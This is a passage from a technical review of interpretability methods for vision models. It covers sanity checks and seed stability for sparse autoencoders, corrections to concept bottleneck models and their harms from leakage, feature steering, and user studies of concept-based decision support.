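An interpretability score means little unless random features do badly on it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this mainly on language models. They trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values and scored them with a standard automatic test. In this test, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The best of these SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.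 On artificial data with known features, three of four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7 to 9% of the features.

The best baseline was not fully random, because its directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. Each direction could still learn to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to its starting point. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder completely, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. On CLIP, they compared trained and random features by looking at pictures. Some trained features in two of the four layers were clearer than random ones, but many in the other two were ambiguous.

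Klotz and colleagues compared trained vision SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. The match with human labels was clearly lower in both comparison cases, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero, so trained vision SAEs find something that random ones lack. Several published metrics did not reflect this difference. One that rewards features for activating on similar images hardly changed, and one that measures how well the SAE preserves similarities between embeddings was higher without training. The first metric closely resembles the Clarity score used to evaluate Sparse CLIP, so small differences in Clarity are weak evidence of readable features.

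### Good reconstruction without readable features

SAEs are based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction and each input as a combination of a few of many nearly perpendicular directions. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs produce features that a person could describe. They trained three types of SAE on three models (DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised transformer) using three datasets, for a total of 27 combinations.

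Their main measure adapts the automatic test from language models. They split each image into a 4-by-4 grid, and a multimodal language model describes every square. A second language model reads the descriptions of five images that strongly activate a feature, along with the activations, and guesses the concept. It then uses that guess and the descriptions of ten other images to predict the feature's activations on them. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

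All 27 SAEs explained at least 89% of the variance in the embeddings, but their average scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Most of the usual metrics did not correlate strongly with one another, and none correlated strongly with this score. SAEs with sparser codes also tended to have more similar directions, whereas under the hypothesis, codes should be sparse and directions nearly perpendicular. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no metric computed without human reference labels is enough to establish interpretability.

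The low scores are weaker evidence against typical SAEs than they seem. In one of the three types, about half of all features were active at once, and in another about a fifth, compared with 0.5% in the SAEs of Colin and colleagues. The third type, at 0.8%, was the only one with sparse codes, and it scored between 0.28 and 0.43. A clear feature can also get a low score if a small square is described poorly. In a survey, the language model's scores correlated with those of human participants at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), but this result is based on only 14 images and two features, "branches" and "water".

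A concept can exist as a direction in the embedding even if an SAE doesn't find it, as the linear probes of Klotz and colleagues suggest. A poor SAE therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, but the results count against relying on an SAE to find human concepts on its own.

### Features that depend on the training run

Even a feature that people recognise may belong to one SAE and not to the model. Two SAEs trained on the same embeddings from different random starting points learn partly different features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether this matters when a researcher deletes a feature to find out what it does. Li paired each feature with the one in a second SAE whose direction was most similar, under a one-to-one matching. He then deleted each in turn and compared the resulting changes $\delta$ and $\delta'$ in the encoder's output:

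$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} .$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A second change in the same direction but half as large would just pass.

The share of pairs that passed was 12% in a middle layer of DINOv2, 41% in a late layer of SigLIP, and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with half as many features. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, so the agreement is not due to chance. But only 8%, 33% and 58% of the features in these three settings, respectively, had a counterpart that passed in all four other SAEs. An explanation based on one SAE's features may therefore describe something that another equally good SAE would not contain.

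Colin and colleagues also trained a second SAE for each model and found that between 50% (CLIP) and 84% (DINOv2) of features had a counterpart in it. Restricting the comparison to those features changed localizability by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored highest. However, Colin and colleagues counted features as counterparts if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.5, whereas all three of Li's settings required a similarity above 0.7 for both the features' directions and the encoder weights that activate them. Fewer of the features Colin and colleagues found may be reproducible than these percentages suggest.

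A check that needs less computation can find most of the unreliable features. Li compared what the two features add to the embeddings at the layer, without running the rest of the encoder. This comparison correctly predicted the outcome for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Someone explaining a pretrained model through an SAE could train a second SAE and keep only the features that agree across the two, but this would leave more of each prediction unexplained.

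## Correcting a prediction through its concepts

A person can read the scores in a concept layer and correct a prediction by overwriting any that are wrong. In the earlier example with two bird species, class A led class B by 1.7 to 0.4. Suppose a birdwatcher sees that the belly is white and the crown is black, and changes the score for yellow belly from 0.9 to 0 and the score for black crown from 0.1 to 1. Class A's total falls to −1 and class B's rises to 2.2, so the model now predicts B, whose probability has risen from 21% to 96%.

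Either correction alone would have put B ahead. With only the belly corrected, B leads 0.4 to −0.1, and with only the crown corrected, it leads 2.2 to 0.8. Such corrections are most useful when the concepts are easier to judge than the class. For example, a person who cannot tell two sparrow species apart may still see whether a chest is striped.

### Measuring the effect of corrections

Researchers usually test interventions by having a program, rather than a person, replace some of the predicted concept scores with the dataset's labels. They then plot class accuracy against the number of concepts corrected. Koh and colleagues ran this test in 2020 on both of their tasks, knee x-rays and birds. On knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten clinical findings reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. On birds, they corrected related attributes together,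 such as all the wing colours, and only if that part of the bird was visible. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups were corrected, because the program chose groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird.

How a model represents its concepts affects how well it responds to corrections. If the final classifier receives probabilities, the corrected value is 0 or 1. Some of the bird models pass on logits instead, which have no obvious correct value. Koh and colleagues therefore set an absent concept to the 5th percentile of its training logits and a present one to the 95th. A joint model that passed on probabilities responded better to corrections, but its species error without corrections was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the logit version.

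How much corrections help also depends on how the model is trained and on its final classifier. On the x-rays, the independently trained model was slightly worse than the others before any correction and the best after all ten corrections, because its final classifier was trained on true concept labels. A linear final classifier gained less from corrections than a small three-layer network did, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. Most recent CBMs have linear final classifiers.

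Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are optimistic. The program makes no mistakes when it corrects a concept. The bird labels in CUB also describe whole species rather than individual birds, so each correction gives the classifier a clue about the species that a person could not provide by looking at an untypical bird.

Accuracy after the first few corrections matters more than accuracy after many, since nobody will check 112 concepts for every photograph. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that CBMs with yes-or-no concepts reach high accuracy when a program corrects most of their concepts, but they start out much less accurate than the paper's own models and improve slowly over the first few corrections. Rounding concept scores to yes or no limits leakage, but it can make a model less useful to someone with time for only two or three corrections.

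People also make wrong corrections. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) finds that models whose concept layers respond more strongly gain more from correct values and lose more from incorrect ones. A strong response therefore helps only if the person is usually right about the concepts.

### When a true correction makes the prediction worse

Replacing a concept score with its correct value can make the prediction worse. Koh and colleagues trained one x-ray model with very little weight on the concept loss, and replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error. Leakage can cause this. In the earlier example of three yellow-bellied species, the classifier distinguished the species by their belly scores of 0.91, 0.94 and 0.97. If a user correctly sets the score to 1 for each bird, the classifier predicts the third species every time, because 1 is closest to 0.97.

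*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns this into a measure. Let $A_{\text{own}}$ be the accuracy of the model's final classifier when it receives the true value of every concept, and $A_{\text{ref}}$ the accuracy of the same kind of classifier trained on true concepts from the start. The intervention score is

$$S_{\text{int}} = A_{\text{ref}} - A_{\text{own}} .$$

If the two accuracies are 95% and 80%, the score is 15 points. The score is a difference because the concepts may not determine the class, in which case no classifier could reach 100%. According to the paper, poor performance after corrections always indicates leakage, but leakage can also be present when performance is good.

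That rule concerns average accuracy after every concept has been set to its true value. On a single image, correcting only some of the concepts can make the prediction worse, even without leakage. Suppose a bird belongs to class A and has a yellow belly and a hooked bill, but the model scores yellow belly at only 0.4, hooked bill at 0.2 and black crown at 0.1. The classifier's weights are the same as before.

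| Concepts corrected | Total for A | Total for B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.4 | A |
| Hooked bill | 0.7 | 1.2 | B |
| Hooked bill and yellow belly | 1.9 | 1.2 | A |

The model's mistakes about the bill and the belly had cancelled out, so correcting only the bill makes the prediction wrong until someone corrects the belly as well.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, study this kind of harm. For a set of corrected concepts $S$, let $R_S$ be the average class loss after the corrections and $R_\varnothing$ the loss before them. The harm is

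$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing ,$$

and a positive value means that true corrections made the predictions worse on average. They call the harm partial if $S$ leaves out some of the concepts, as it nearly always would in practice.

Verghese and colleagues mainly study models that give the final classifier some unnamed numbers alongside the concept scores, to make up for an incomplete vocabulary. Espinosa Zarlenga had argued that such leakage is harmless under two conditions: the unnamed numbers contain all the class information that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept stays in that concept's own score. Verghese and colleagues prove that these conditions are not enough by constructing cases in which the second holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes, yet correcting a concept increases the loss by an arbitrarily large amount. The unnamed numbers stay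 fixed during a correction, so the classifier may receive a combination of inputs that it handles poorly. The proof does not show how common such cases are.

In experiments by Verghese and colleagues, correcting concepts tended to do more harm when the vocabulary was less complete. An existing remedy, which trains the model to do well when every concept has its true value, reduced the harm from correcting every concept but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting only some. They therefore add a penalty whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss. Training with both the remedy and the penalty made harm from partial corrections much rarer and smaller while preserving concept and class accuracy.

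### Letting one correction change related concepts

When a user corrects one concept in an ordinary CBM, the scores for the other concepts do not change. If a user changes "black crown" from absent to present, the score for "black forehead" stays the same, although the two usually occur together and the model may have missed both for the same reason. The classifier then receives a combination of scores that may never have occurred in training.

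Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a small module to a finished CBM that estimates how the concepts' logits vary together. It treats them as draws from a multivariate normal distribution with means $\mu$, the CBM's own predictions, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. When a user sets the logits of the concepts in $S$ to new values $\eta'_S$, the expected logits of the remaining concepts $R$ become

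$$\bar{\mu}_R = \mu_R + \Sigma_{R,S}\, \Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\, (\eta'_S - \mu_S) .$$

Suppose the logit for "black crown" has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with the logit for "black forehead". Raising the crown's logit by 5, from −2 to 3, raises the forehead's logit by 0.6 × 5 = 3. If the forehead's logit was −1, it becomes 2, and the probability of a black forehead goes from 27% to 88%.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this on CUB, correcting the most uncertain concepts first. They plotted accuracy against the number of corrected concepts and summarised each curve by the area under it, which is roughly the average accuracy along the curve.

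| Model | Species accuracy, no corrections | Area under the curve | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 67.4% | 0.955 | 2.0 hours |
| Covariance trained with the whole model | 65.5% | 0.967 | 2.3 hours |
| Covariance added afterwards | 68.4% | 0.968 | 12 minutes |
| Added afterwards, trained with corrections | 68.2% | 0.970 | 3.9 hours |

The 12-minute version provided most of the benefit, although it did less well than the model trained as a whole over the first few corrections. The times in the last two rows cover only the added module, which needs an existing CBM. The version trained with corrections took longer than training a whole model from scratch, so it saves no training time, but it does leave the original CBM unchanged. Switching the module off restores the original predictions exactly, which could matter if a regulator has already approved the model.

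The study also uses only the CUB dataset, which favours the module because its species-level labels let the module learn which attributes belong to the same species. If a bird has one unusual feature, accurately correcting that concept could lead the module to change other concepts that were already right.

### Correcting a model without a concept layer

Koh and colleagues argued in 2020 that explaining an ordinary classifier after training does not let users correct its predictions. A linear detector may find "yellow belly" in the embedding, but this does not show how to change the embedding so that only the belly is different. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to make such a change in any trained neural network.

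1. Train a probe $q$ to predict the concepts from the embedding $z$, using a small set of images with concept labels.
2. Take the corrected concept values $c'$ from the user and search for a new embedding $z'$ that the probe reads as $c'$ but that stays close to the original.
3. Pass $z'$ to the rest of the network, $g$, and read off the new prediction.

The search minimises

$$\lambda\, L_C\big(q(z'),\, c'\big) + d(z, z') ,$$

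where $L_C$ is the concept loss, $d$ is the distance between the two embeddings, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the probe's output must match the correction.

The simplest case has one concept, a linear probe with direction $v$ and a linear classifier with weights $w$. If the probe has to match the correction exactly, the smallest change moves the embedding along $v$, and the class score changes by

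$$\Delta s = (c' - v \cdot z)\, \frac{w \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2} .$$

If an embedding is (2, 1) and a probe reads only the first number, the concept scores 2. Correcting that score to 0 changes the embedding to (0, 1). The score for a class with weights (1, −1) then falls from 1 to −1, but the score for a class with weights (0, 1) stays at 1 because its weight on the first number is 0. A probe can therefore detect a concept accurately even when correcting that concept doesn't change the prediction.

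Laguna and colleagues define intervenability as the average reduction in class loss that corrections produce:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, L_Y(g(z),\, y) - L_Y(g(z'),\, y) \,\big] .$$

The average is over images and choices of which concepts to correct. A value of zero means corrections make no difference on average, and a negative value means they do harm. The same definition applies to a CBM, with concept scores in place of embeddings. If a network responds poorly to corrections, $g$ is fine-tuned to predict the correct class from the edited embeddings. The encoder stays frozen, so its embeddings remain usable for other tasks.

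Their most practical test used chest x-rays from a Boston hospital. The task was to detect whether an x-ray showed any finding, and the concepts were 13 labels extracted from radiologists' reports. Corrections did not improve the original network, but they did improve it after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network was also more accurate than the CBM, both with and without corrections. Without corrections, the area under the ROC curve was 0.808 for the fine-tuned network, 0.789 for the original and 0.765 for the CBM. A CBM built on the frozen network scored 0.801 without corrections, but corrections helped it slightly at best and sometimes made it worse.

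The choice of task makes this result less impressive. Most of the concepts are findings, so a doctor who could correct all of them would already know whether the x-ray showed a finding. The fine-tuned network was also trained on examples of the edits it would receive in the test, while the CBM was not, so the comparison does not show that a concept layer is a worse place to make corrections.

On other data, the results depended on whether the concept vocabulary was complete. On synthetic data whose concepts fully determined the class, corrections were much more effective for CBMs than for untuned networks, and fine-tuning removed this difference. With an incomplete vocabulary, the ordinary network was more accurate than the CBM, and fine-tuning made corrections more effective without losing that advantage. Corrections lowered the accuracy of a CBM built on a frozen network in this setting,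 probably because of leakage.

The method still needs images with concept labels to train the probe and for fine-tuning. In one synthetic test, corrections remained effective with 0.5% of the original labelled set. Labels from CLIP also worked on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using an encoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. However, a probe trained on incorrect CLIP labels would edit the embedding in the wrong direction. The user must also be able to edit the network's internal numbers, which most commercial models do not allow.

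The corrections do not make the original prediction easier to explain. The network can respond correctly to "no yellow belly" even if it based its first answer on the background. A concept layer would prevent the network from using the background unless the concept scores leaked information about it.

### Changing the same concepts in every image

An intervention can also change a model's behaviour on all images at once, for example to stop it using the background. Sammani and colleagues tried this on the model whose final classifier comes from text embeddings. They tested it on 140 ImageNet photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds. The test was based on Waterbirds, a dataset designed to expose models that classify birds by whether the background is water or land.

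The five reported models began at 53 to 54% accuracy on a two-way choice, barely better than guessing. Multiplying every score except those of the bird concepts by 0.1 raised accuracy to about 59%, and setting the bird concepts to zero lowered it to between 41 and 44%. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the improvement amounts to only six to nine photographs out of 140, and a model with 59% accuracy is still of little use.

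A second test used ten ImageNet classes with five concepts for each. For every image, Sammani and colleagues set the five concepts of its correct class to zero. Accuracy fell by about 20 points, for example from 96.8% to 76.0% with ResNet-50. The drop is evidence that the concepts matter, as they argue, but the model still chose the right class about three quarters of the time using only the concepts written for the other nine classes. A user who deleted every relevant concept would usually see the same prediction.

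### Steering with sparse features

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to edit a pretrained model, and they need no concept labels. If a feature has activation $a_j$ and direction $d_j$, multiplying its activation by $\gamma$ changes the embedding to

$$z' = z + (\gamma - 1)\, a_j d_j .$$

A $\gamma$ of 0 removes the feature, and a $\gamma$ of 2 doubles it. Adding only the difference keeps the part of the embedding that the SAE cannot reconstruct.

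Edits of this kind can improve accuracy. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) computes a direction from an image's sparse features and adds it to CLIP's embedding. Zero-shot accuracy rose on all three datasets and with both encoders tested. But nobody inspects or chooses the features, so this is an automatic adjustment and not a way for a person to fix a mistake.

To fix a mistake, a person needs a feature they can recognise and whose value affects the model's output. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) looked for such features among the 65,536 in an SAE trained on CLIP embeddings of ImageNet. They named each feature automatically and scored how well the name fitted. To test a feature's effect, they gave LLaVA a blank white image, set the feature to a high value and asked for one word describing the picture. The feature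 scored well on this test if the word was close in meaning to its name.

Only 19% of the features were above average on both scores. About 39% were above average on interpretability and 44% on steering, so roughly 17% would pass both if the two were unrelated. Knowing that a feature has a clear name therefore does little to predict whether changing it will have the named effect. The SAE also had no feature for 27% of the ImageNet concepts in VLG-CBM's vocabulary, or for 45% of those in another list.

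Their remedy combines an SAE with a concept layer. They delete the features with the lowest combined scores, keep about 30,000, and add a unit for each concept the user wants but the SAE lacks. They train the new units using CLIP's similarities as targets. Averaged over three generative models, this raised the interpretability scores by 32% and the steering scores by 14.5%. Part of the gain comes from deleting features that scored badly on nearly the same measures. With LLaVA, the added concepts had clearer names than the remaining SAE features (0.32 against 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1) but steered slightly less well (0.23 against 0.26). The experiments steered generated text and pictures, so they do not show whether adjusting the new units would correct a classifier's predictions.

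In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) edit features to find out what they mean before anyone relies on them. They change a feature in the patch embeddings of DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, then decode the result into an image. One bird feature was active on pale tails in flight, so it could have represented colour, pose or flight. Increasing it turned the tail feathers white, so the feature represented colour.

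GPT-5.6 Terra, a multimodal language model, was used to test whether such edited pictures help. It had to choose which of two new images activated a feature more strongly. On a bird dataset with DINOv3 features, its accuracy was 73.0% when it saw example images of high and low activation, and 74.8% when it also saw the edited pictures. Accuracy improved in seven of eight combinations of dataset and encoder, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, so most of the information was already in the example images.

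This control is also imprecise. Gu and colleagues passed the edited pictures back through the encoder and checked whether the feature had changed as intended. It changed in the right direction 64.4% of the time for features of individual patches and 87.0% of the time for features of the whole-image embedding, which they edited through combinations of patch features. Some of these failures may come from the decoder, but a CBM has no equivalent problem because the corrected score is the number the classifier receives.

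### Whether people make better decisions

All the results so far assume that someone notices the wrong concept and corrects it. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave CBMs to 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology, who each judged ten skin images, and to 104 people playing blackjack. Concepts made participants agree with the model more often but did not significantly improve their accuracy, and some of their trust was misplaced. Only 7 of the 12 doctors changed any concept, and 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's answer. The groups were small, and because no group worked without a model, the study could not measure how much the models helped overall.

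Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran a much larger test, with 705 participants in two experiments. One asked 342 people to tell two similar sparrows apart, Le Conte's and Savannah, and the other asked 363 people to tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones. Each person judged ten items, selected so that the model was right on eight, and received no feedback. The researchers assigned each person to one of four conditions: no support, the model's predicted class, the class with the detected concepts, or the class with concepts the participant could switch on and off.

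The bird model was a CBM on a frozen CLIP encoder, with six concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat". Its concept detectors were trained on the other 198 species in CUB, so they could not memorise what these two sparrows look like. Bogani and colleagues also chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand, so the conditions were close to ideal for a CBM.

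| Support | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 76% |
| Predicted class | 79% | 81% |
| Class and concepts | 82% | 83% |
| Class and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On birds, both groups that saw concepts were significantly more accurate than people working alone, while the group that saw only the predicted class was not. But neither concept group was significantly more accurate than the class-only group, which is the comparison that isolates the effect of the concepts. On emails, all three kinds of support helped, with no significant differences between them. People with concepts did only slightly better than the model alone, which would have scored 80% on the same items.

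Participants used the switches more often on wrongly detected concepts than on correct ones. On birds, they changed only 33% of the wrong concepts, and 5% of the correct ones. They were right on 88% of the birds for which they changed at least one concept, and on 79% of the others. On emails, where the concepts were vaguer ("operational tone", for example), they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones, and making changes had no significant effect on accuracy.

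About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them from the bird experiment raised the editing group's accuracy to 86%, barely significantly above the 79% of the group shown only the predicted class (p = 0.049). The remaining participants had chosen to edit, and may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the same exclusion did not bring a comparable improvement on emails. But it still raised the group's odds of a correct answer on emails, from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of people working alone, so participants' carefulness could explain much of the advantage.

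Exclusions also complicate the bird experiment's comparison with people working alone. The researchers excluded 209 of 551 participants, most of them for failing attention checks, and the failures were concentrated in the group working alone. The people who remained in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the model's benefit look smaller than it was.

Seeing concepts did not increase trust in the model. People who edited concepts agreed less that the system could outperform a novice than people who saw only the predicted class. Their lower trust may be reasonable, since they had seen the model's mistakes. Wrong concepts may also lead people to reject a correct answer. When the model was right, participants who could see but not edit the bird concepts had 28% lower odds of following it for each additional concept error. This decline was not statistically significant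 on its own, but it differed significantly from the result for people who could edit, who showed no such decline.

Concept explanations therefore improved decisions compared with no help, but the experiments do not establish that they help more than the model's answer alone. The best evidence that they do comes from people who actively corrected the bird model, a self-selected group. Each task had only two classes and six concepts. With 200 species and hundreds of concepts, people would have more reason to want help but also much more to check. Neither experiment included a pretrained model with concepts detected alongside it, or a multimodal language model explaining its answer in words, so neither shows whether people need a concept layer to get the same benefit.
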